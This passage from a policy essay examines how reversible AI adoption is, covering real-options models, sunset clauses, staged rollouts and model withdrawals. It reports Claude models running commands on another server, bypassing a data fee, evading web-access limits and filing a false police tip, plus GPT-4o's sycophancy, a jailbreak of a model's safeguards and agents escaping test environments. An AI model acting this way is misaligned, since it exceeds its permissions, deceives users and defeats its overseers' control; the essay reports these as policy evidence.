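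Gans also questioned whether governments should always keep alternatives alive. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), he modelled two competing technologies, either of which may be harmful. Research on the one that lags behind makes it easier to switch if the leader proves harmful. But research on the leader may improve it so much that it is worth keeping despite the harm. He found that making companies liable for harm often works better than banning a technology in advance, because they then consider possible harm when choosing what to develop.

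*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company can expand a technology but never shrink it, and may know more about its dangers than the regulator does. Each period, the regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and it revises the limit as evidence arrives. A company that stops short of the limit has presumably seen a reason for caution. Since the company has more to gain from success than society does, or less to lose from failure, stopping is good for society too.

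Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that no other rule guarantees a better worst case across everything the company might know or want. They also showed that a regulator has no reason to abandon the limit later. This second result eases the worry that safeguards wear away, but it assumes a regulator that always pursues the public interest, and the erosion described earlier mostly came from pressure to pursue other goals. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

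Two other models from 2026 cover what adopters gain or lose besides information. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* covers the skills people lose when AI does their exploring for them. In this model, private users value the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems less than society does, so they adopt too much AI. Past a threshold this ability collapses suddenly, so a hospital would be wrong to expect its reversal cost to rise smoothly. Moderate use can still benefit everyone, because some of the effort that AI replaces was redundant.

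*Pilot Early, Commit Late* compares deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting. A company that deploys now builds around today's models and captures only part of later progress. For example, if the value of the best models rises from 10 to 20 and the company captures 40 per cent of the improvement, it ends up with 14. A company that waits can use the newer models but has learned nothing about its own operations, while one that runs a pilot learns something about them at limited cost. A company can therefore have good reason to commit late even if AI does no harm.

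These models assume, rather than measure, how AI harms come to light and what reversal costs. Acemoglu and Lensman give different advice from Gans mainly because their assumptions differ, so a regulator would first have to find out which assumptions fit the system it is dealing with.

### Irreversible rules, costly delay and unbounded losses

The same sums apply to rules that are hard to undo. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that the costs of a policy, like the damage it is meant to prevent, may be irreversible. Suppose the hospital can wait only because a law bans the system, and repealing the law would cost *r*. Waiting is then worth 7 − 0.7*r*, since there is a 70 per cent chance that the system is good and the law has to be repealed. If *r* is above about 7, permanent adoption is better. Anyone who counts the cost of reversing AI adoption should therefore also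 count the cost of reversing restrictions on it.

The benefits lost by waiting can also exceed the value of what is learned. If a good system were worth 20 per period, permanent adoption would be worth 16 and waiting 14. In Pindyck's example, the firm should likewise build at once if the factory costs less than $642. He also notes that a firm may be unable to wait if a competitor is about to take the market. Governments that fear falling behind in AI make a similar argument, although if two governments both reason this way, each may give up an option it would have preferred to keep.

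A more serious difficulty is that the calculation needs probabilities and a limit on the loss. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal's three conditions for a decision to be a real option: the right to act later must be credible, the possible loss must be bounded, and there must still be a meaningful decision to make. An AI system that could do irreparable damage in the first period fails the second condition, even if switching it off afterwards costs nothing.

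Suppose the hospital can reverse its adoption without loss, so that adopting is worth 8, but adopting carries a small chance of a first-period disaster with a loss of 1,000. If that chance is one in 100, adoption is worth −2 and the hospital should wait. If it is one in 10,000, adoption is worth 7.9 and is better than waiting. For a new kind of AI system, nobody has the records to tell these two probabilities apart. If the possible loss has no upper limit, any probability above zero could outweigh everything else.

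Sunstein proposed two principles for such cases in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. Sunstein bases this second principle partly on the distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. He also thinks people tend to underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes.

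The first principle explains why a regulator should pay for flexibility but not how much. The hospital should pay up to 5 for the chance to wait, but calculating that figure requires probabilities that Sunstein's regulators don't have. Sunstein later described the payment as a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. With cumulative lock-in, the timing of the freeze matters a great deal. If regulators impose it after one hospital has adopted, all ten can still choose either option at little cost, but if they wait until the tenth has adopted, the freeze protects an arrangement that no hospital can afford to leave.

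## Whether expiring laws expire: sunset clauses and temporary commitments

A sunset clause ends a law or permission on a set date unless legislators renew it. Legislators can use one to try to guarantee a decision before reversal becomes too difficult. Supporters of the law then have to win a vote to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would have to win a vote to end it. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, write that this "flips the burden of proof".

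In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier describes sunset clauses that end a law on a set date, which suit emergencies, and others that let legislators extend it after a test period. Legislators who allow an extension have to decide how long the test lasts, what evidence counts, how large a majority renewal needs, and whether the renewed law will expire again.

### Expiring restrictions and expiring permissions

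A sunset clause protects against lock-in to AI only if it ends a permission to use AI. When the permission lapses, the use it allowed becomes unlawful again, and whoever relied on it has to go back to the earlier arrangement. A sunset clause on a restriction guards against being stuck with a bad rule, but once the restriction lapses, people can use AI more freely.

Recent proposals for AI mostly put expiry dates on restrictions. Dickinson and Frazier want expiry dates on duties such as documentation and audits, because they fear that hasty laws will outlast their purpose. Finke's five-year limit on training would also lapse by default. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Had it become law, states would have regained the power to restrict AI only after a decade in which people had come to depend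 on AI.

One reason for this pattern is that most uses of AI need no permission. A company can adopt a chatbot without a law authorising it, so there is no authorisation to expire. Legislators would first have to require authorisation, which is easier for public agencies than for private firms, and then limit how long it lasts.

Even when a permission lapses, the software is still installed and the trained staff are still gone. Suppose parliament allows the agency with ten offices to automate one every eight months, starting at once, for a fixed number of years:

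| Length of permission | Offices automated when it ends | Cost of undoing all | Harm that this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 years | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| 4 years | 7 | 49 | 42 |
| 6 years | 10 | 100 | 60 |

If the permission expires after three years, legislators who have seen the harm can let it lapse with a net benefit. After four years, a lapse would do more harm than good, so sensible legislators would renew the permission and the sunset clause would protect nobody. The right length also depends on how fast the agency automates. If it automates an office every four months, all ten will be automated by the time a three-year permission ends.

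### Sunset reviews in American states

The longest record of sunset laws comes from American states. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and 35 states had one by 1982. Under these laws, officials review an agency's work before a set date, and the agency closes on that date unless the legislature votes to keep it. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens 1982) surveyed all 35 states and found that they had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies, closed almost one in five, modified one in three, and kept fewer than half with little or no change.

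Those figures suggest that the threat of closure was real, at least at first, though they come from officials involved in the reviews, and the survey's publisher, the campaign group Common Cause, had promoted sunset laws since 1976. Closures soon became rarer. *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (Daniels, 1994) cites counts of 271 closed bodies by 1982 and 325 by January 1989. If the two counts are comparable, states closed about five times as many bodies in the first six years as in the next seven, perhaps because they began with boards that few people would miss.

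By then, 12 of the 36 states that had adopted sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. In most of the 12, part-time legislators with few staff struggled to carry out the reviews. The laws also did not necessarily shrink government. Florida, for example, closed 90 agencies and created 104.

Texas has kept its system, and the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, about 7 for every 100 reviews, and abolished another 54 but transferred or consolidated them. Since 2001, 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations have become law, so the reviews affect how agencies work more than whether they survive.

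In 2009 the bill to renew the Texas Department of Transportation failed, and according to the Texas Comptroller, the legislature held a short special session to keep the department going. The department would have closed by default, but the state could not do without it. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission (2025) reports that nine of the 12 bodies under review in 2024–25 did not face abolition. A benefits agency that could no longer work without AI would be much more like the transportation department than a minor licensing board, and legislators would probably rush to renew its permission to use AI too.

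Renewal votes also attract the people who gain most from renewal. In 70 per cent of the states Stephens surveyed, the average public hearing drew 25 people or fewer. A third of respondents said they heard only from the licensed professionals the agencies regulated. Pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected the reviewers' advice. Almost half the states also lacked good measures of agencies' performance. The supplier would certainly attend a hearing on an AI permission, but claimants might not know about it.

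### Surveillance powers and the assault weapons ban

Congress never passed a general sunset law for federal agencies, although the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* counts more than 70 sunset bills in the mid-1970s alone. Congress does put expiry dates on individual laws, such as Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows American intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners overseas. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, so the temporary permission seemed to have become permanent.

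Renewing Section 702 became difficult in April 2026. House leaders proposed a five-year extension and then one of 18 months, which about 20 Republicans and most Democrats blocked. The House settled for ten days (PBS, *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies*, 2026). After the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed, Congress added another 45 days on 30 April (The Washington Times, 2026). In June another House vote failed, which left Section 702 about to expire for the first time (DiMolfetta, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, 2026).

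Congress let Section 702 lapse even though the government said that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on information collected under it (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). By mid-July, more than a month later, lawmakers did not appear to be in a rush to restore it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

This is the best evidence that a sunset clause can end a permission on which powerful agencies depend, even after 18 years of renewals. Opponents had never had a majority for repeal, and they did not need one. But the permission lapsed because of a deadlock during a separate fight over who should oversee the intelligence agencies, not because Congress had reviewed the programme and concluded that it should end. A similar deadlock could also end a permission that was doing a lot of good.

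It is also unclear how much surveillance stopped. CBS News (2026) reported a debate about what a lapse means. The court that oversees the programme approves it for up to a year at a time, and officials argued before earlier deadlines that an approval could outlast the statute. Similarly, an AI permission could lapse while contracts signed under it still had years to run.

The federal assault weapons ban, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, is a clear case of an expiring restriction. The Cato Institute's *Sunrises without Sunsets* (1995) mentioned the ban while arguing that sunset provisions had not been very effective in practice. Congress did not renew the ban, so it ended in September 2004 and people could again buy the weapons it had covered. The ban had exempted weapons that people already owned, so even while in force it did not restore the situation before those weapons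 were sold. A restriction on AI that exempted systems already in use would not undo their deployment either.

### How temporary laws usually end

A few famous laws are weak evidence of how often temporary laws expire. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary laws in a study of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, did expire, which contradicts the common belief that legislators nearly always renew them. Temporary laws also rose from 3.49 per cent of the laws passed by the first Knesset to 15.41 per cent of those passed by the 19th.

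However, a law can expire because it is no longer needed. If a parliament funds flood relief for a year and the flood recedes, the law's expiry doesn't show that anyone corrected a mistake. Bar-Siman-Tov's findings also cast doubt on the idea that legislators use temporary laws as experiments.

Legislators may use sunset clauses simply to get bills passed. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel studied bills in the 2007–08 US Congress and found that a sunset clause made a bill more likely to pass. Opponents will sometimes accept a law for five years that they would reject if it were permanent. Frazier warns that supporters can exploit this by promising a faithful review, after which the political mood shifts, the review leaves out important evidence, and the temporary law becomes permanent. If opponents would otherwise have blocked an AI permission, this outcome would be worse than having no sunset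 clause.

Legal scholars disagree about what repeated votes achieve. Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws let legislatures learn from experience before committing. Rebecca Kysar, who studied expiring tax breaks, argued that they let lawmakers repeatedly extract support from the groups that want renewal. Both may be right, depending on whether anyone collects evidence between votes and whether people other than the beneficiaries take part.

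### Reviews without expiry: the EU's digital laws

The European Union relies more on review clauses than on sunset clauses. Review clauses require officials to examine a law at intervals but leave it in force if they do nothing. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel checks eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against 14 criteria for how well they can adapt. He concludes that the laws can detect change but hardly respond to it.

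About three quarters of the laws require officials to collect some data on their effects. Only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires real-time monitoring, and only of very large platforms. Two of the eight laws require machine-readable reports. Six use phrases such as "where appropriate" that make revision largely optional. Reviews typically come every three or five years, and the first review of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, is not due until 2030.

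In all eight laws, only the European Commission can initiate a revision. National regulators may notice a problem first, but they can only advise. This is a weaker criticism than it seems, because the Commission proposes nearly all EU legislation, so the same criterion would count against most EU laws.

The AI Act does better than most of the others. Officials must review its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year and its governance every four years. The Act also names events that could justify a revision, such as technological breakthroughs and new risks to health or fundamental rights. When such an event occurs, though, the Commission "may" propose a change but does not have to.

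Schrepel's criteria describe the text of the laws, so they can't show how officials will behave. American experience suggests that behaviour matters a great deal. Frazier reports that between 2001 and 2006 nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 per cent of the time.

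The economist Mario Draghi called for a pause in the timetable of the EU's AI Act. Schrepel replied, in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, that a pause would only delay rigid rules unless the EU also added ways to adjust them based on experience. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, due to start in August 2026, until the supporting technical standards and guidance were ready. The duties would start by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system.

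So the Commission can respond within a few years of a law's adoption when it wants to, but it had to propose new legislation, and the change loosened a restriction. That may have been sensible, since companies can't easily follow rules whose technical standards don't exist yet. But the AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their makers change them significantly. Systems meant for public authorities do eventually have to comply. If the exemption date moves with the duties, each postponement exempts more systems.

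### Laws triggered by events

Laws tied to fixed dates suit AI poorly because nobody knows how quickly the technology or its use will change. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes passing laws now that take effect only if AI develops in particular ways. Some would have a trigger, so that once models reached a chosen benchmark, for example, companies would have to stop training them on material about human behavioural weaknesses. Others would use a sliding scale, such as access rules for medical research models that grow stricter as the models become more capable. A law could also prepare for opposite outcomes, restricting children's access to AI if it harms their education and funding AI in schools if it helps.

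OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have voluntarily committed to certain safety measures if a model gains certain abilities. Skladany considers these commitments insufficient because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties, and leave each company to decide what is safe enough.

A legal trigger has an important advantage over an ordinary amendment: legislators vote for the restriction before the technology has many users, so they don't have to find a new majority once companies and agencies depend on it. They can still repeal the trigger before it takes effect. Skladany counts this freedom to amend as a strength, but companies that see the restriction coming also have time to lobby against it.

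Someone also has to choose the threshold. Dickinson and Frazier point to two state bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, that used the computing power behind a model as a sign of its risk. The bills were meant to cover only the largest models, but many more have passed the threshold or soon will. Computing power may also be a poor measure of the relevant harms.

Triggers based on harm may come too late. Skladany suggests that mounting job losses could trigger extra unemployment benefits or higher taxes on the rich. These measures might help people who lost their jobs, but by then employers would have reorganised around AI, and the measures would not reverse that. A trigger based on adoption can take effect sooner. Suppose the permission for the ten offices ends when the fifth office automates, unless parliament votes to continue. At that point full reversal is still worth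 its cost, however fast the agency has moved.

Even then, parliament may have to vote without the evidence it needs. If the agency automates an office every four months, the vote comes after 16 months, but the harm takes two years to appear. Parliament would have to hold the agency at five offices and wait, so it would need the power to pause expansion as well as to end it.

A sunrise clause keeps a law from taking effect until a condition is met. Dickinson and Frazier want AI rules to wait until the regulator has the expertise to enforce them. Frazier gives the example of California's privacy agency, which fell behind on its rule-making deadlines until a court imposed an extension. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act also made the start date depend on readiness. If the delayed law restricts AI, AI use can spread while the regulator prepares. A sunrise clause on a law that permits AI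 use would slow that spread. For example, an agency could not automate another office until it had shown that it could return the previous one to human staff.

### Reauthorisation clauses and Intelsat

MacAskill thinks AGI could enforce commitments indefinitely, so in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* he proposes that major new laws and institutions should end unless people reauthorise them. They might expire after 20 years, or after AI systems had done a set amount of computation, which would bring the vote forward if AI sped up events. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

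MacAskill thinks sunset clauses are most useful where nobody yet knows enough to decide well. His examples are the rights of AI systems, the ownership of resources in space, and the governance of a project to build AGI. Temporary rights for AI systems, or a temporary mandate for an AGI project, would be permissions that expire, unlike most sunset clauses others have proposed for AI.

His main historical example is Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, explains why the founders chose temporary terms. The United States wanted to move quickly and started with about 60 per cent of the votes. European governments accepted this partly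 because the United States promised to renegotiate later, when everyone expected its technical lead to have shrunk.

The renegotiation changed the balance of power. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent, moved management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system, and made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. The United States thus gave up control it had held at the start, which leading countries rarely do.

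But the interim terms had no expiry date. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, which the UK Foreign Office published in 1966, kept them in force until permanent terms replaced them. The members were supposed to aim for January 1970, but they missed that date by three years, and the interim terms continued. A government that liked those terms could therefore gain from delay, and American negotiators had wanted them to last as long as possible.

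The agreement also limited what members could undo. Any permanent arrangement had to protect their existing investments and keep to the principle of a single global system. The United States had used its early influence to secure geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and suited its military and diplomatic aims. MacAskill and Hadshar describe the United States as trading later influence for speed and control over the first important decisions.

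Intelsat therefore shows that temporary terms can persuade countries to join, and that members can later redistribute votes. It gives little evidence that members can reverse early technical choices, which for an AGI project might include the system's goals. Intelsat's members also renegotiated while America's partners were catching up. If a country's lead in AI grew during the interim period, its partners would have less power to demand better terms than when they joined. A true reauthorisation clause would at least end the project's legal authority on a set date unless it was renewed, but the partners would still need some way to make the project stop.

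## Whether an AI system can be withdrawn after release: staged rollout

When a permission to use AI expires, somebody still has to take the system out of use. This is easiest while few people depend on it, so developers and agencies often choose a staged rollout. They release the system to more users, or for more uses, in stages and decide at each stage whether to continue, stop or withdraw it. Unlike a sunset clause, which limits how long people can use a system before the next decision, a staged rollout limits how many people can come to depend on it.

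### How a staged rollout works

Suppose the hospital that wants AI to sort its referrals starts with one clinic. Before the trial, it decides what to measure, such as how often the system marks an urgent referral as routine, and sets a limit at which it would stop, say one urgent referral in 200. After three months, a named doctor compares the results with that limit and decides whether to add more clinics. Before adding any, the hospital switches the system off for a week to check that nurses can still sort referrals by hand.

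Without these steps, a hospital could choose its measures after the trial, when it can usually find one that improved. The trial might grow simply because other clinics ask to join, without anyone deciding to expand it. The plan for withdrawing the system might also fail because nobody had tried it.

A staged rollout preserves reversibility only if harm appears while the group of users is still small, somebody has the authority to stop the rollout even if colleagues want to expand it, and stopping remains practical.

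Suppose the agency with ten benefit offices automates one office, then three, then all ten. Full reversal is worth doing at one office or three, but not at ten. If the harm takes two years to appear, the agency has to stay at one office for at least two years, then at three offices for another two to catch any harm that a single office would not reveal. An agency that completed all three stages in a year would be no better protected than one that automated every office at once.

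### Effects that appear only at full scale

Some faults escape a small trial only because they are rare. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one case. With 50,000 users, the chance is over 99 per cent, so a larger trial solves this problem.

Other effects depend on how many people use the system, and even a well-run small trial can be misleading about them. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and the employer chooses by a lottery that gives a letter polished by AI twice the weight of an ordinary one. If only one applicant uses AI, their chance of a job rises from 10 per cent to about 19 per cent, and a trial would correctly show a large benefit. If all 100 use AI, everyone's chance is 10 per cent again, and the employer learns less from the letters.

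The trial compared one AI user with 99 people who wrote their own letters, but after a full release nobody would still be writing their own. Similarly, a trial with a few thousand workers can't show how a government would treat its citizens once it no longer needed their labour, which is a concern in gradual disempowerment.

One partial remedy is to release the system to everyone in one place. If every applicant in one town had the AI tool, researchers could see how local employers responded. Similarly, an agency that feared losing its last human complaint handlers could automate every office in one region and none elsewhere. But this doesn't reveal effects on a national labour market, or effects that take longer than the trial to appear.

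### Hosted models and published weights

How far a developer can undo a release depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on servers it controls and answers users' requests from there.

| Form of release | What the developer can do about a fault | What it cannot undo |
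|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | Replace the model or switch it off for everyone | What users have already done with its answers |
| Hosted model inside other companies' products | The same, though those products may stop working | The same, plus any disruption to those companies' customers |
| Weights shared with selected partners | Require the partners to delete their copies | Copies that a partner leaks or secretly keeps |
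| Published weights | Remove the official download and publish a corrected version | Every copy that people have already downloaded |

Publishing a model's weights is close to strictly irreversible. A government could ban the model's use, and websites could stop offering it, but people could keep running their copies in private. They can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. A correction reaches only those who choose to install it.

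OpenAI nevertheless released the weights of its model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for the time, and the company worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. OpenAI published a version with about 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

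These stages gave researchers nine months to study smaller models before the largest came out. At each stage OpenAI could withhold the next model but could not recall the ones it had already published. It also had no authority to stop others from releasing similar models. In August, two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model, the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding.

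A company that hosts its own model can release it in stages and undo them. In 2026, Anthropic built two versions of one model with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, was for general release. If the safeguards on Fable 5 failed, Anthropic could withdraw it and let the vetted partners keep using Mythos 5.

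### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed timeline:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
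| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and, late that night, changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The whole correction took about five days, in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran standard test sets and safety evaluations, and experts tried the model by hand. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The test set results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went by the users' reactions.

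OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the small scale of the test was probably not why the company missed the fault. A larger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them individually may also have worked badly in combination. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. An official who approves each office separately can likewise miss the combined effect.

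Reverting the update was easy because OpenAI still had the previous version, ran the model on its own servers, and had given users only a few days to get used to the new one. It could not undo what people had done on the model's advice. The rollout offered little protection because it reached all users in about a day and the company recognised the problem two days later. If OpenAI had limited the update to a tenth of users for a week, far fewer people would have received it, though the warning signs would also have been weaker.

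OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy, let some users opt in to trying new models early, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even if the A/B results looked good. This is how Lindblom expected officials to learn from small mistakes.

### Removing a model that people rely on

OpenAI found it much harder to remove GPT-4o altogether. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and the company changed its mind within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing responses. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update because it took this trait too far, but four months later the same trait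 helped make the model hard to remove.

OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company used their feedback to change the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gave users more control over a model's tone. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day.

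Even 0.1 per cent of 500 million people would be half a million, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were making their own versions. But this time OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal. It had made withdrawal easier by giving people six more months and a closer substitute. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

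OpenAI makes similar allowances for organisations. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets customers whose work relies on older models keep using some of them for a limited period. Retirements have since become fairly routine, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

These cases are only weak evidence that people could reverse a decision to use AI at all. Every ChatGPT user who lost a model got a replacement, whereas the agency with ten offices would have to give the work back to human staff. ChatGPT's users could only complain or cancel their subscriptions, yet that was enough to get GPT-4o restored within a day. Officials and suppliers who depended on a benefits system would have more ways to resist its removal.

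### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

A company can also stop something before it reaches customers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models:

- using a software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
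- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on web access.

Anthropic judged that these actions had done minimal harm, but it switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It said it would keep access off until it had confirmed that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). The tools had blocked every case in the report. This condition sets in advance when the suspension can end, much as a limit chosen in advance determines when a trial stops, although here Anthropic also judges whether the condition has been met. Anthropic appears not to have restored access by early December.

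The problem took much longer to notice than to stop. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

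This case also shows that an AI system can affect many people even when few can use it. Anthropic had not released anything to the Philadelphia police, but a model with web access could reach them from inside a test. The early stages of a rollout therefore have to limit what AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, can reach as well as who can use them.

Anthropic could suspend access with fairly little disruption because no customer depended on its internal tests. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026) reports that the company had also recently resumed external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, with new safeguards, about a month after pausing them. Managers may be more willing to order a suspension if they know how they can lift it.

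### A government order to withdraw two models

Companies made all the decisions above themselves, but in June 2026 the US government forced a withdrawal. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The models had been out for only three days (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone.

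AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the government acted after researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without such a bypass.

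The models came back in stages. After two weeks, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

A government can therefore get a hosted model withdrawn almost immediately, even if its developer objects. Withdrawal was easier in this case because people had hardly begun to rely on the new models and could still use Anthropic's older ones. The same order a year later might have disrupted thousands of organisations. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have come three days too late to withdraw the models.

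Strong powers to stop a release can also cause harm. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, and Fable 5's users lost access for 19 days over a fault whose seriousness was disputed. A staged release would have been less disruptive. AP also reports that OpenAI, at the administration's request, initially limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved.

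### Regulatory sandboxes and the European Commission's powers

Governments can also supervise the early stages of a release. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's close supervision and is temporarily exempt from some rules. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) write in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up the first sandbox in 2016 and that more than 70 jurisdictions have adopted the idea. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI.

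A sandbox is one of the few permissions for AI that expire by default. When the test ends, the company loses its exemptions and has to meet the ordinary rules or stop. The system should have few users then, so it should be easy to withdraw.

Sandboxes have so far provided little evidence about withdrawing AI systems. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues note "a relative lack of success stories" in cooperation between regulators and companies, which makes companies hesitant to take part. Some also fear that a sandbox won't protect them from penalties under other laws, such as the EU's rules on medical devices.

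Deckenbrunnen and colleagues want regulators to make more use of technical sandboxes, test environments that measure properties such as accuracy, security and bias. If companies tested their systems in comparable ways, regulators could combine the results and the Commission could use them to revise the rules. This would help with faults in individual systems, but much less with effects that depend on how many people use a system. Regulators who work closely with a company, or whose country wants to attract AI firms, may also find it harder to end a test that is going badly.

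The Commission can act after a release too. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The AI Act lets it ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. A recall would work for a hosted model, but for published weights it could do little more than remove the official download.

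The Commission does not appear to have restricted any model yet. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could remove a model from the market but could not stop a company from running a dangerous test on the next one.

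### How often regulators withdraw conditional drug approvals

Medicine has a much longer record of provisional release. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases. A company can sell such a drug on early evidence, such as tumour shrinkage, but must run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. If the trials fail, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

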